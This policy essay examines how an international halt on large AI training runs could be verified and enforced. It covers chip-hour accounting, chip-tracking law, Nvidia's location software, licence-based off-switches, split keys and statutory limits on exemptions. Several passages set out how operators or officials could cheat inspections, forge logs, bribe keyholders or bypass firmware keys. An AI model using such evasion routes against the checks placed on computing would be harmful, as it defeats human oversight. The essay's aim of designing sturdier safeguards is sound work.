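Inspecting data centres in person requires no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that it could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors.

Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. Under Scher and Thiergart's accounting method, an operator has to show that its logged jobs leave too little chip time for a forbidden run. One H100 at half speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for more than 85 percent of those hours, they can rule out a forbidden run within that month.

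A patient cheat could spread the run over a year. The same site has 43.8 million chip-hours in that time, and inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of them. If ten such sites could work together, inspectors would have to account for about 99.9 percent of the combined chip-hours. Small gaps in the records add up, and better methods for training across many sites make those gaps more useful to a cheat.

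Inspectors also have to check that the logs are true, which they can do by re-running some of the jobs. If all jobs are equally large, a share *f* of them is logged falsely, and inspectors re-run *n* at random, the chance that they miss every false entry is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 percent of jobs logged falsely, re-running 300 jobs is a modest amount of work for a large data centre and leaves about a 5 percent chance of missing every false entry.

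Finding somewhere to re-run a job is the harder problem, because it means handling the operator's code and data. The two countries would need a data centre that both trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably identify jobs from outside signs such as power use if a state were trying to deceive them.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, partly because they set a different test. They consider monitored chips controllable because inspectors could, in the worst case, cut the power to any site they could not verify. This is technically sound, but it leaves open how a government would keep hospitals, banks and ordinary AI services running while the experts argue. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave aside law, cost and sovereignty, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other.

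### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in June 2026. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The Secretary could accept any of the following:

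- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted server;
- another method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department would report its plans to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. Two years after enactment it would assess stronger mechanisms, and could take another two years to require them. If the bill became law this month, basic tracking could start as late as December 2027 and stronger tracking as late as the end of 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, as the blogger Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

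Tracking would cost the government very little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people might manage the rules and paperwork, but they could hardly investigate many missing chips as well.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two good criticisms of the version a House committee approved in March. That version called for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, and an operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. It also allowed the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but did not require it to. Rehman wants to make the record mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty.

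Huizenga's version keeps both weaknesses and adds another. In the March text, the final rule had to make companies notify BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but in the June text the rule "may include" such a requirement. This would let the department decide whether companies must report failed checks, even though it reportedly ignored smuggled chips.

The bill would also give the Secretary new things to bargain with. The required mechanism may vary "by geographical region and by party" in light of foreign policy objectives, so the Secretary could offer lighter tracking as a favour or threaten heavier tracking as a punishment. The Secretary could also waive the requirements after finding that they harm American competitiveness and national security, and that existing export law cannot deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. Congress would get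 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but the Secretary would not need its approval.

The bill also leaves room for the industry to accept tracking in return for looser export controls. The department's reports to Congress must include any recommendations for loosening controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. Six companies backed the bill in a letter predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This exchange is reasonable because tracking reduces the risk that the controls address. It would stop being reasonable if Washington threatened to withdraw approvals from tracked customers in a dispute over tariffs.

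None of this would apply to chips inside the United States. That makes sense for an export law, but a halt would have to cover American data centres too. China is unlikely to accept inspection of its chips under a system that exempts the country with the most chips.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main American trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have technical experts evaluate the technology before requiring it.

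However, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and who co-sponsors the bill, said that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He made the remark in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

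Other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

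Alphabet, though, tracks chips it owns in buildings it runs, so the people being tracked have little reason to cheat. The trade groups have a stronger point if they mean that nobody has tested location checks worldwide against a state determined to defeat them. That is a good reason to combine the checks with inspections and keep improving them, but a weak reason to wait, since companies cannot test a system at global scale without deploying it.

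Nvidia settled much of the argument on 30 November 2026, the day before congressional hearings on how its chips had reached China. It announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. It relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it resembles the timed-reply method. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) notes that Bloomberg's reporters described the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

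The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not extend it to overseas customers that use their chips themselves.

A private tracking system can also become a bargaining tool. Nvidia decides which neoclouds get its scarcest chips, and *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now asks for their customer lists before allocating any. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said that if promising to install the software helped to win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". Customers will accept a great deal of monitoring to get chips, but the company running the monitoring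 makes money by selling to them, so it has a motive to be lenient with large buyers.

### The H20 back-door dispute

China had already shown how a rival might react. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, hidden ways for outsiders to get in. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

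Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device designed to let the government decrypt users' communications. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year.

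China published no evidence of a back door, but the proposals its regulator cited were real. Foster had told Reuters that spring that he wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up, and that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

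The accusation may have been partly an excuse, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Huawei's chips and went on to restrict the H200 for months. But its concern was also plausible. The United States was openly discussing how to control chips after selling them and had just shown that it would bargain over who could buy them. Chinese officials would therefore have asked Nvidia the same questions whether or not their concern was sincere.

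American critics of the Chip Security Act foresaw a wider version of this problem. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would create an impression of "deepening U.S. government control" over American AI technology, even where companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations. Supporters can point out that the bill does not require a kill switch, and Huizenga's version states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to demand one. But it does not forbid the Secretary from doing so, and it preserves the department's other powers. An outright prohibition would reassure foreign buyers more, although a halt might eventually need a disabling function that both sides had agreed on.

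### What to collect, and who should see it

A tracking system that collects less data is easier to trust. Enforcing an export control requires knowing only whether a chip is in a permitted country. Enforcing a halt also requires knowing the chip's identity, the monitored site that holds it and how many of its hours inspectors have accounted for. Neither requires the names of a data centre's ordinary customers, the questions they ask or the weights of their models. Timing a chip's replies gives only a rough location, which is useful here because a circle 300 km wide can confirm the country without revealing the address.

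Even a short list of chips and sites is sensitive, because an enemy could use it in a war to target a country's largest data centres. If only one government holds the list, its partner has to trust that government, but if both hold it, each learns things about the other that it could misuse.

A country could list its chips and give its partner only a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that reveals nothing about the entry but changes if anyone alters it. The partner would later choose entries at random, ask to see them and send inspectors to find the chips, but it would never see most of the list. As with re-run jobs, 300 random checks would very probably expose a list in which 1 percent of the entries were false. Fingerprints cannot show that the list is complete, so inspectors would also have to compare it with production records from TSMC and the other manufacturers.

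Rules on use need a similar check. An agreement could let officials consult the records only to enforce the halt, and bar them from using the data for commercial intelligence or in disputes over tariffs or with a company. It could also require every query to be logged where both governments can read it. Huizenga's version relies instead on the confidentiality rule in existing export law, which is a loose standard for data about a rival's computers because it lets the Secretary release information when that is in the national interest.

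Both sides would also have to believe that the equipment does only what its makers claim. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as open-source software, so a customer's engineers can read the code that runs on their servers, but they can't use it to find out what else is in the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and examining one thoroughly is slow, expensive and likely to destroy it. A small, separate verification device would be easier to inspect than the chip. Britain and Norway tried this approach starting in 2007, jointly designing equipment to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead worked. Each side could take apart a random sample of the chip verification devices before installing the rest.

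These choices would make some of the five ways of trading a halt harder:

| Design choice | Way of trading it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A register that the partner can sample | Slack enforcement | Chips made before the register began |
| Timed replies, with failures reported to both sides | Slack enforcement | Remote use from another country |
| Inspections at random times | Slack enforcement and secret sales of exemptions | Sites that nobody has declared |
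| Accounting for chip-hours | Secret sales of exemptions | Exemptions sold openly |
| The same tracking rules for every country | Exchange of lighter tracking for a concession | Exchange of the halt itself |
| Limits on use, with a shared log | Diversion to another purpose | A government that breaks the limits openly |
| Verification devices that both sides can take apart | Diversion, by exposing hidden functions | Flaws that neither side finds |

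The table omits suspension by order because records cannot prevent it. Good records would only let the partner find out quickly that training had resumed.

The United States is building its tracking system now, to keep chips away from China, and might later ask China to accept something similar as neutral. That would be difficult because Chinese negotiators would remember where the system came from. Commerce officials could reduce this problem with little effort while they write the first rules. They could publish the method for timing replies, let trusted bodies in other countries run some of the servers, and keep the tracking software separate from anything that can shut a chip down.

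## Decide who can switch chips off and on, and what happens by default

Chip records can't stop a training run. To stop one, a government needs a way to disable chips. The designers of that mechanism must decide whether a chip keeps running or stops when nobody acts, and how many keyholders must agree to change that.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

With a remote shutdown command, chips run until they receive an order to stop. A keyholder signs the order and sends it over a network, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down. But the chip's owner controls the network and can block the order. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

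A command may also fail to reach a chip even when its owner cooperates. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a US government project whose data centres are disconnected from outside networks to prevent theft. A president who wanted to stop training there would have to go through a designated staff member.

An expiring licence works the other way round, since the chip stops unless permission arrives. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version of this, known as offline licensing:

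1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.
2. The chip checks that the file names it, that the signature is genuine and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and starts work.
4. It subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

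Regulators would impose a halt by no longer issuing licences. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence file to it by hand.

The halt would not take effect at once, because chips could run until their licences ran out. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. In that time, 10,000 H100s at half their rated speed could perform almost three times the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. With a three-month licence, they could perform about 39 times the ceiling. Owners could also save up licences in case of a halt, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after seeing proof that a chip has used its old ones.

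For a site of that size, licences would have to run out within about two days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no data can leak out of an isolated data centre. Such short licences may be hard to support on existing chips, which Petrie warns may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of write-once memory. If each licence used up one of 100 bits, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting at least 18 days.

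### Who must act, and who can sell

Suppose a company is willing to bribe officials so that it can train a model the government ought to stop. If chips run by default, the officials only have to do nothing. A bribed official can call the evidence unconvincing and never send the stop command, and it would be hard to prove why. If chips stop by default, officials have to sign a licence before the company can train the model, and their signatures show who agreed.

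The default also changes how many keyholders the company has to win over. If four of five must agree to send a stop command, the company needs only two to refuse. If four of five must agree to renew a licence, it needs four to agree. In general, when *k* of *n* keyholders must agree to an action, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it.

The two designs are more alike once a command has stopped a chip, provided the chip stays off until keyholders sign an order to restart it. If it restarts by itself after a set period, the halt ends when keyholders do nothing, which is again what a buyer would pay them to do.

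A default gives little protection if one agency can easily override it, as BIS did when it extended the pause on the Affiliates Rule.

Automation can weaken the default too. Millions of chips would need renewals every few days, so regulators would have software sign the renewals. Chips would then run by default again, until someone turned the software off. It would be better to issue two kinds of licence. Software could renew licences for ordinary permitted work, while keyholders would personally sign those for large training runs. Petrie's 2024 design can't do this, because it counts clock cycles without distinguishing between kinds of work.

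The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues achieves something similar without special chips. A training run large enough to need approval can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing. If the agreement's technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to power them off. The draft would also let the agreement's governing council deactivate chips remotely, once suitable technology exists.

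### What engineers could build, and when

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let a chip block some kinds of work and allow others. It puts a secure processor in the same tamper-proof casing as the AI chip, where it can inspect and block any data or instructions going in or out. The secure processors would pass one another a running count of the operations behind each piece of data. They could therefore stop a training run once it reached a set number of operations, even if it used thousands of chips.

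*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks inside the AI chip. Each would disable an essential function unless it found a current licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 0.5 percent to an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to get the chip working again.

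None of these mechanisms is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated hardware off-switches and remote disablement as plausible and shared cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", but found no working prototype of any of them. It cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

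*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many chips already sold lack the firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a chip) needed for on-chip mechanisms such as location reporting. Developers could also combine those chips with newer, tracked ones to get past a compute limit unnoticed. Petrie thinks, based on Nvidia's product documents, that the H100 does have the necessary security features. In 2024 he estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and deploy firmware licensing within a year. But owners would have to install the update, and few would willingly install one that lets others switch off their chips. Petrie suggests that governments compel them, or make the update a condition of easier access to new chips.

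| Method | Chips already sold | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Possibly H100s and others with similar security | Within a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate, but open to physical tampering |
| FlexHEG | A basic version, as sealed enclosures around existing servers | One to three years for the enclosures, several years for the full design |
| Embedded off-switches | No | Need a new generation of chips |
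| Cutting the power | Yes | Available now, but stops permitted work as well |

For the next few years, a halt would mostly depend on inspectors and power switches. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort: states power off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Each country would lose the income and services it gets from running existing models, so its companies would press hard for the halt to end. Hardware that stopped only the dangerous work would reduce that pressure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledges that not all mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready to deploy.

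### Splitting the key

If only one person holds the key that switches chips off and on, an attacker needs to bribe or threaten only that person. Designers can instead store the public keys of *n* keyholders in the chip and require at least *k* of them to sign each order, a rule known as *k* of *n*. The check takes only a few lines of code. The chip ignores unknown signers and duplicate signatures, counts the valid signatures and accepts the order when the count reaches *k*.

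If each keyholder independently yields to a bribe or threat with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them yield is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders from *n*. Take five keyholders who each yield with probability 0.2, and a rule that three must sign to end a halt. The chance that exactly three yield is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12 percent. Adding 0.64 percent for four and 0.03 percent for all five gives about 5.8 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single keyholder.

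That is the risk from one attempt, and a determined buyer will make more. The last column below is based on one independent attempt every month for a year.

| Signatures needed to end the halt | Gives way on one attempt | Gives way within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single keyholder | 20% | 93% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The yearly figures are probably too high, because someone who refuses a bribe one month is likely to refuse it the next. But a halt meant to last for years still needs more than a three-of-five rule. A badly chosen rule can also be worse than none, since a buyer can more easily win over any two of five people than one particular person.

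The calculation assumes that the keyholders are independent. Under a three-of-five rule, if one government controls at least three keys and yields with probability 0.2, the risk goes back to 20 percent. If three governments held two keys, two keys and one key, any two of them could end the halt, and the risk would be 10.4 percent. Formal independence may not be enough, because a mineral embargo puts pressure on every keyholder in the country at once.

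Shared keys can also block a justified halt. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree to impose one, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of being convinced by the early evidence of danger. The halt then goes ahead only 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if one keyholder decided alone. If only two had to agree, it would go ahead 66 percent of the time.

### Separate thresholds

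It makes sense, then, to require fewer signatures to start a halt than to end it. In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse imagines, any member of staff who suspects an imminent danger can stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the project's board must vote by a supermajority before work continues past certain checkpoints. Five keyholders could adopt a similar scheme:

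| Decision | Signatures | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose an emergency halt for 14 days | 2 of 5 | Training continues | False alarms |
| Extend it indefinitely | 3 of 5 | The emergency halt ends | Three keyholders can let it lapse |
| Exempt one training run | 4 of 5, published | The run stays banned | Four can sell an exemption openly |
| Lift the halt | 4 of 5 | The halt continues | Two can demand favours for their consent |

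The decision to extend a halt is the easiest to corrupt, because a buyer who has won over three keyholders only needs them to stay silent. Designers could make the halt continue unless four keyholders voted to end it, but then any two could keep AI development halted indefinitely. Holding a recorded vote on a fixed date would at least force the silent keyholders to explain themselves.

FlexHEG firmware could require a different number of signatures for each kind of decision. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update could also change these thresholds, or the list of people who may sign. Changing either must therefore take at least as many signatures as the decision with the highest threshold. Otherwise, three keyholders who could not lift a halt could lower the threshold to three and then lift it.

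If chips lock when their rules expire and all the keyholders must approve each new set, any one keyholder can blackmail the others by threatening to refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends letting a majority extend the existing rules if a keyholder refuses. But a group could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could help expose this by reporting which rules they were running. Another possible remedy is to keep each key inside a device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting orders, but nobody has worked out the details.

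### Hospitals, stolen keys and dependence

Nvidia's graphics processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and the company warns in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. The worry is reasonable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines. A FlexHEG chip that had to install new firmware every few months would run a similar risk with each update.

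Most of Nvidia's examples, such as the chip inside a scanner, would fall outside a well-drafted halt, which needs to cover only AI chips in data centres. Hospitals and power companies that rent AI services from a large data centre would still be exposed to the halt. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent fallback for them, in which chips with expired licences could still work in small groups or run programs that the authorities had already approved as safe. But keyholders could not force owners to fix any flaw later discovered in the fallback.

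A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes for expired licences. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. That would be enough for a small hospital system. But 100,000 H100s at 1 percent can do the same amount of computation as 1,000 at full speed, and could reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. The fallback therefore has to limit how many chips can work together as well as how fast they run.

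*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes finer control by restricting the fast memory that AI work relies on. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent, with little effect on the rest of the chip. The simulations covered running finished models, not training them. An 80 percent cut would only make a forbidden run take five times as long, so throttling is better suited to gaining time for an investigation than to enforcing a long halt.

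A thief who stole a regulator's only key could license any chip. Splitting the key means the thief has to steal several. But Petrie points out that the chipmaker has its own key for signing firmware, and anyone who obtained it could install a version that never checks for a licence. One dishonest employee or a court order served on Nvidia could therefore bypass all five independent keyholders. FlexHEG prevents this by requiring the keyholders' signatures on firmware too. Keys can also get lost, and under a four-of-five rule, nobody could renew a licence after two were lost.

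Keyholders might use their power to coerce others. Ansari calls the authority to disable chips remotely "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. Individual licences make coercion easy, because a keyholder can deny one to a single company or country. Rules that apply equally to all chips are safer, though a majority could still write a rule that mainly hurts one rival. In the worst case described in *International Security Applications*, a state secretly finds a way to free its own chips and then refuses to sign renewals for everyone else's. Letting a majority approve extensions and providing a permanent fallback would limit the damage, but the fallback wouldn't let the other states resume advanced research.

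The last objection is that countries would depend permanently on whoever renews the licences. If the agreement collapsed, their chips would still need signatures from governments that might by then be hostile. A state that can make its own chips could gradually replace them with unrestricted ones, as China probably would, but most countries can't. Each country could hold a sealed reserve of licences valid only for permitted work. A year's supply would keep its hospitals and businesses running while it found other chips, and would not help it train a forbidden model. The reserve would be safe only if the chips could distinguish permitted work from training.

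### Which trades hardware can stop

Hardware can prevent the government from suspending a halt by order alone. If restarting large training runs required four signatures from people outside the Commerce Department, a notice like the one that prolonged the pause on the Affiliates Rule would not restart any chips. This works only if the president can't dismiss those people or order them to sign.

Chips could also make secret exemptions very difficult to sell by rejecting any training licence that the keyholders had not entered in a shared log. Google's Chrome browser has applied a similar rule since 2018, rejecting new website security certificates unless there is evidence that they are in a public log. A company that bought an exemption would then have to use it where its competitors and the partner country could see it.

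Hardware is less effective against slack enforcement and diversion. An unlicensed chip stops even if inspectors are lax, but an old chip in a hidden data centre keeps running. If keyholders refuse to renew a company's licence, its chips stop whether the reason is a dangerous model or a political quarrel.

Hardware also cannot prevent a trade that enough keyholders want. If four of the five agree to give up a halt in return for rare earths, their signatures will be genuine and the chips will start.

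## Write the statute: limits on suspending, selling and diverting the power

A chip can check that four of five keyholders have signed an order, but not who appointed them, why they signed or what anyone promised them. In the United States, Congress would have to settle those matters by statute. Export law doesn't settle most of them, which is why BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule by issuing a short notice.

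Congress has tried to restrain presidents in this way before, on satellites, arms sales, sanctions and tariffs. Some kinds of wording have constrained them much better than others.

### Fixed bans, waivers and one-way rules

The closest precedent for a chip ban concerns satellites. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned the export of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, but it let the president waive the ban in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton waived it repeatedly. In February 1998 Clinton granted a waiver for Loral, whose chairman was a leading donor to Clinton's party, while the company was under investigation for helping China's rocket engineers. Investigators found no evidence that the donations had influenced Clinton, but the law required so little justification for a waiver that he could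 not easily prove they hadn't.

Later that year Congress moved satellites to the munitions list, which the State Department controls more strictly. In 2013 it relaxed the rules for most countries but kept the ban on China, which a president can now waive only case by case, after 30 days' notice to Congress. No American satellite appears to have flown on a Chinese rocket since 1999. Congress's hostility to such exports probably mattered as much as the wording of the law. One drawback of the ban was that a European manufacturer began building satellites without American parts, and China launched those instead.

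Congress can also limit what a president may do and for how long. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts listed tariff laws with such limits. One allows duties of up to 50 percent, another allows 15 percent for 150 days, and others require an investigation or public hearings first. These limits are of little use if the president can switch to another law. On the day he lost that case, Trump announced a tariff under the 150-day law, and in July, as the 150 days ran out, he announced new tariffs on 60 trading partners.

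Required findings have a similar weakness when the official who wants the result also writes the finding. The chip tariff, for example, hardly fits the finding used to justify it. A halt statute should require a narrower finding that outsiders can check, such as whether a proposed training run is below the ceiling.

Congress could also let officials tighten a rule but never loosen it, as it did with energy standards for appliances. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration set a strict standard for air conditioners, and the Bush administration replaced it with a weaker one in 2002. States and consumer groups sued, and a federal appeals court restored the strict standard in January 2004. Under a similar halt statute, an agency could lower the ceiling on training runs by itself, but only Congress could raise it.

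### Banning payment in every form

Export law forbids licence fees, but the government collects 25 percent on the H200 by calling the charge a tariff. A halt statute would have to forbid payment under any law, not just under its own terms.

In *Learning Resources*, six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and the government could not name any statute in which it did. A president whom Congress authorised only to license, limit and forbid training runs would therefore have trouble charging for permission. But unless the statute explicitly bans it, a government could still use Section 232, the basis for the chip tariff, to charge for an exemption.

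Companies can also pay the government in shares. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised the company. A government that owns part of an AI developer gains whenever it exempts that developer from a halt, even if nobody pays for the exemption. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel wants an oversight board and briefings for the Pentagon's direct investments. Those measures could expose a conflict of interest, but for a halt it would be safer to bar the government from owning shares in any company that applies for an exemption.

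Some charges are harmless. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review a major application, whether or not the agency approves the drug. Inspectors under a halt could likewise charge for their time at published rates that don't depend on the decision.

### Why Congress cannot simply veto a deal

The statute cannot let Congress cancel unwanted relief by a simple vote. For about 50 years Congress wrote such powers, called legislative vetoes, into law, often allowing a single chamber to overrule an official. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to deport him. Nearly 300 legislative veto provisions were on the books by then, but the Court did not think their popularity made them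 constitutional. It held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires both chambers and then the president's signature or a vote to override a veto.

Since *Chadha*, Congress has had to use a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. The president who arranged the relief will normally veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can preserve the deal by voting against the override.

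Three laws give Congress time to try:

- Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance.
- The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 barred the president from lifting statutory sanctions on Iran while Congress reviewed the nuclear deal, for up to 60 days in the summer.
- Section 216 of the 2017 sanctions law requires a similar review before a president eases many of the sanctions on Russia. If the change would significantly alter American policy, the president must also tell Congress why the sanctions were imposed in the first place.

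Opponents of relief often won a majority under these laws and still lost.

| Relief under review | Votes against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986 | Both chambers voted to block; the Senate override got 66 votes of the 67 needed | Sale went ahead without the Stinger missiles |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 58 senators of the 60 needed to end debate | Sanctions lifted |
| Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, 2019 | House 362 to 53; 57 senators of the 60 needed | Sanctions lifted |
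| Arms for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, 2019 | Both chambers voted to block; the Senate override got 45 votes to 40 | Sales went ahead |

Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one of these resolutions, and in 2019 the administration skipped the waiting period by declaring an emergency over Iran. But the reviews may have improved some deals before the vote. President Reagan dropped the Stingers to win over senators. Before the Treasury lifted sanctions on Rusal, the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska had to cut his stake in its parent company from about 70 percent to 45. That condition was at least related to the reason for the sanctions.

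A halt statute could avoid the two-thirds problem by reversing the default, so that relief takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Either chamber could then stop a deal by doing nothing. The Atomic Energy Act applies this rule to nuclear cooperation agreements that do not meet its usual conditions. In 2008 President George W. Bush needed approval for one with India, and Congress gave it within a month. The procedure can therefore be quick, though most members already supported that deal.

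Either chamber can avoid even a guaranteed vote, because each controls its own procedures. The National Emergencies Act entitles members to a prompt vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025 House leaders wanted to avoid a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs, so the House resolved that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days. This tactic would not work under an approval rule, because the halt would continue until Congress voted.

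### Courts and the problem of delay

Courts can enforce limits that Congress cannot, but they may take too long. A trade court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs in May 2025. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, lower courts paused the rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026. In those nine months, 100,000 H100s at half their rated speed could perform more than a thousand times the 10²⁴ operations the draft agreement allows. Because a court can't reverse a training run the way it can refund a tariff, the statute should keep a disputed run stopped while the case is pending.

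The wording of a prohibition also determines whether a court will hear the case. Even though export law shields BIS from most lawsuits, in Dong's view a court could still hear a claim that the bureau broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. "No official may exempt a training run above the ceiling" would meet that standard, but "Officials should give due weight to safety" would not.

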